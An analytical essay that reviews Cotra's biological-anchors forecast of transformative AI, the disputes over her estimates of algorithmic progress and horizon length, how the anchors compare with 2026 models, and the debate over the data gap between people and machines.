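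Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of about 30% a year, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on everything a transformative model would need.

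Her adjustment therefore accounts for roughly a third of the error in this input. The rest came from the source, whose 68% was already far below the observed 200%. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy problem, with most of the improvements already made, while the frontier still had a lot of room to improve.

Scale may have mattered as well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method saves 10% of the computation in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times as large. A measurement on a network as small as AlexNet would miss most of that gain.

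The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which is 11 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 20 years, by 2040. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take less than 11 years, until about 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because she expected spending and prices to level off. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's fuller model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

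Alexander concludes that the rest of the report held up well, and that the choice of anchor mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. This seems to understate the effect of the anchors. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about five years to cross at the observed growth rate and nine at the assumed one. The choice between them mattered nearly as much as the error in algorithmic progress.

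### A dispute over the post-mortem

A reply on LessWrong rejects Alexander's defence and sides with Yudkowsky. Its first point is that multiplying several guesses often gives a good estimate, but only when every guess is roughly right. The errors then partly cancel, because some guesses are too high and others too low. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error in the product is 2^√5, or less than fivefold. But Cotra had to guess a horizon length somewhere between a second and 32 years.

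The reply also rejects the argument that the extremes cancel out. If an economist forecasts modest growth only after averaging in a chance that the world ends and a chance that aliens arrive with better technology, the average might look sensible, but nobody should trust the economist's judgement about the cases in between. The reply puts the evolution anchor, whose total comes mostly from worms, in the same class as those extreme scenarios.

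Its other objection is that training compute did not drive progress in the way Cotra expected. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering and so use more computation each time they run. According to the reply, this is the sort of change in approach that Yudkowsky had said would make the calculation obsolete.

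The timing gives this some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Alexander acknowledges the change but thinks it too small to explain an error of 20 years. Reasoning models do use the same kind of network as earlier models, trained first on the same kind of text, whereas Yudkowsky had expected something more like the invention of the aeroplane.

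Cotra's model would have given a date that looks reasonable today if one growth rate had been corrected, so it had some use. Nobody can yet tell whether its anchors were close, because no one has built a transformative AI model.

### The anchors beside the models of 2026

Existing models still offer a partial test. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. A commenter there points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

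Training compute grew about 320-fold in the six years from GPT-3 to models trained with 10^26 FLOP. That is 2.6-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.8-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. For these models, at least, physical computation grew about as she expected, but developers got more capability from it than expected. Kaplan likewise writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

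The anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so 10^26 FLOP has to be adjusted for later progress to be comparable. At threefold a year, six years of progress make algorithms about 730 times as efficient, so a 10^26 FLOP model is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP by 2020 methods. This is seven times the lifetime anchor's median, but less than a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor's. The conversion is rough, but algorithms would have had to improve tenfold every year for such a model to reach the short-horizon median.

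Such models have produced impressive results in mathematics and physics. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable settled the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

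They do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but none of six models met the full standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

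Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. Mollick's standard is matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

These results count against the lifetime anchor as a forecast about ordinary neural networks, since developers have apparently passed its median without producing a new Industrial Revolution. They don't count against Byrnes's version, which assumes a different algorithm. But they also suggest that the larger anchors were too high. If one or two more orders of magnitude are enough, the requirement will be between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP. Cotra gave that range little weight, with only about 12% on the lifetime anchor and the lower half of the short-horizon anchor combined.

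Current models also come surprisingly close to meeting the two conditions that Cotra thought unlikely. DeepSeek-V4 uses 49 billion parameters on each token, at about two FLOP per parameter. If a subjective second covers three and a half words, the model performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. That is within the range Cotra considered too small, about 20,000 times less than the brain-sized network in her calculation and about a third of GPT-3's figure.

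Most of its training also has a very short horizon, because each next-token prediction is scored immediately. Yet models trained mainly in this way can finish long pieces of work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The length of a task is different from Cotra's horizon length, though Alexander's post-mortem treats the two almost as one. METR's result suggests that a model can learn to do a day's work from mostly short-horizon training, without practising on 10^14 separate days.

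Karnofsky had raised this possibility in 2021. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly, even though an essay looks like a long task. But reinforcement learning adds longer samples, since an agent may work for hours before it finds out whether it succeeded. Feedback is also slow on the tasks that models still do badly, such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing, so long horizons may still matter for those.

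### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Writers who accept the same data gap between people and machines have drawn very different conclusions from it. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need very little hardware, and guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card will eventually be enough to train it from scratch and run it at human speed. He argues that if people learn from so little data, an algorithm exists that needs far less data than current ones, and therefore less computation. He has since said that the data gap is only a minor reason for his view, and that his estimate of what the brain computes matters more.

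His guess is right only if that estimate is very low. A good gaming card performs about 10^14 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. Divided over 10^9 seconds of experience, a year's computing comes to 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of experience, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. If the training took ten years, the figure would be 3 × 10^13, just inside the range.

Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, concluded from the gap that general intelligence is far away, with less than one chance in 1,000 of arriving before the end of 2032. Bouchard defines general intelligence partly as the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a system with many slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. The main example is AlphaStar, which by Bouchard's figure practised for 60,000 years. Even someone who had played StarCraft for 16 hours a day from birth to age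 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, or less than 1/2,500 as much. (The June 2026 LessWrong essay on sample efficiency works out AlphaStar's practice from its training speed and gets 13,300 years, which would cut the ratio to about 580.)

Bouchard argues that more data can't make up for this. Nobody records most therapy sessions or closed-door negotiations, and in many jobs the situation changes before a slow learner could collect enough examples. These obstacles are serious, and Epoch AI's results on real work are consistent with them. But two of Bouchard's other arguments no longer hold. Bouchard argued that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, which the mathematical results of 2026 refute. Bouchard also argued that models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, but Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft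 from recordings, and Generalist's robots learned new tasks after training mostly on recordings of people.

The LessWrong essay rejects both inferences. Its author thinks that known factors explain most of the gap: people start with better priors, receive more than text, have larger brains, and probably practise in their imagination. If so, the gap is not evidence for a secret algorithm or for a missing component that researchers have no idea how to build. Methods that save data also tend to need more computation, since EfficientZero V2 has to plan and replay experience, and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining has to write new documents. The author therefore expects training a general intelligence to take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer graphics card can supply.

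Some of those explanations are stronger than others. Brain size explains little of the gap if the Chinchilla law holds, and the best gains from training on scarce text are still far too small to close it. The essay may also overemphasize the tradeoff between data and computation. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, and at that pace they would improve by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years. That would bring the essay's requirement down to Byrnes's level without any discovery about the brain, though the pace may not last.

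Byrnes replied that his view and Bouchard's are compatible, since both think that today's algorithms lack something fundamental. They disagree about how soon somebody will find it. We can't infer the timing from the size of the data gap, because a missing idea might take two years to find or fifty.

The essay adds that machines may not need to learn from as little data as people do to have enormous effects. Each person takes years to acquire their skills, but a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. Even if the model needed 100 times as much data as a person, automating a job could still pay, as long as the job doesn't change faster than the company can retrain the model.
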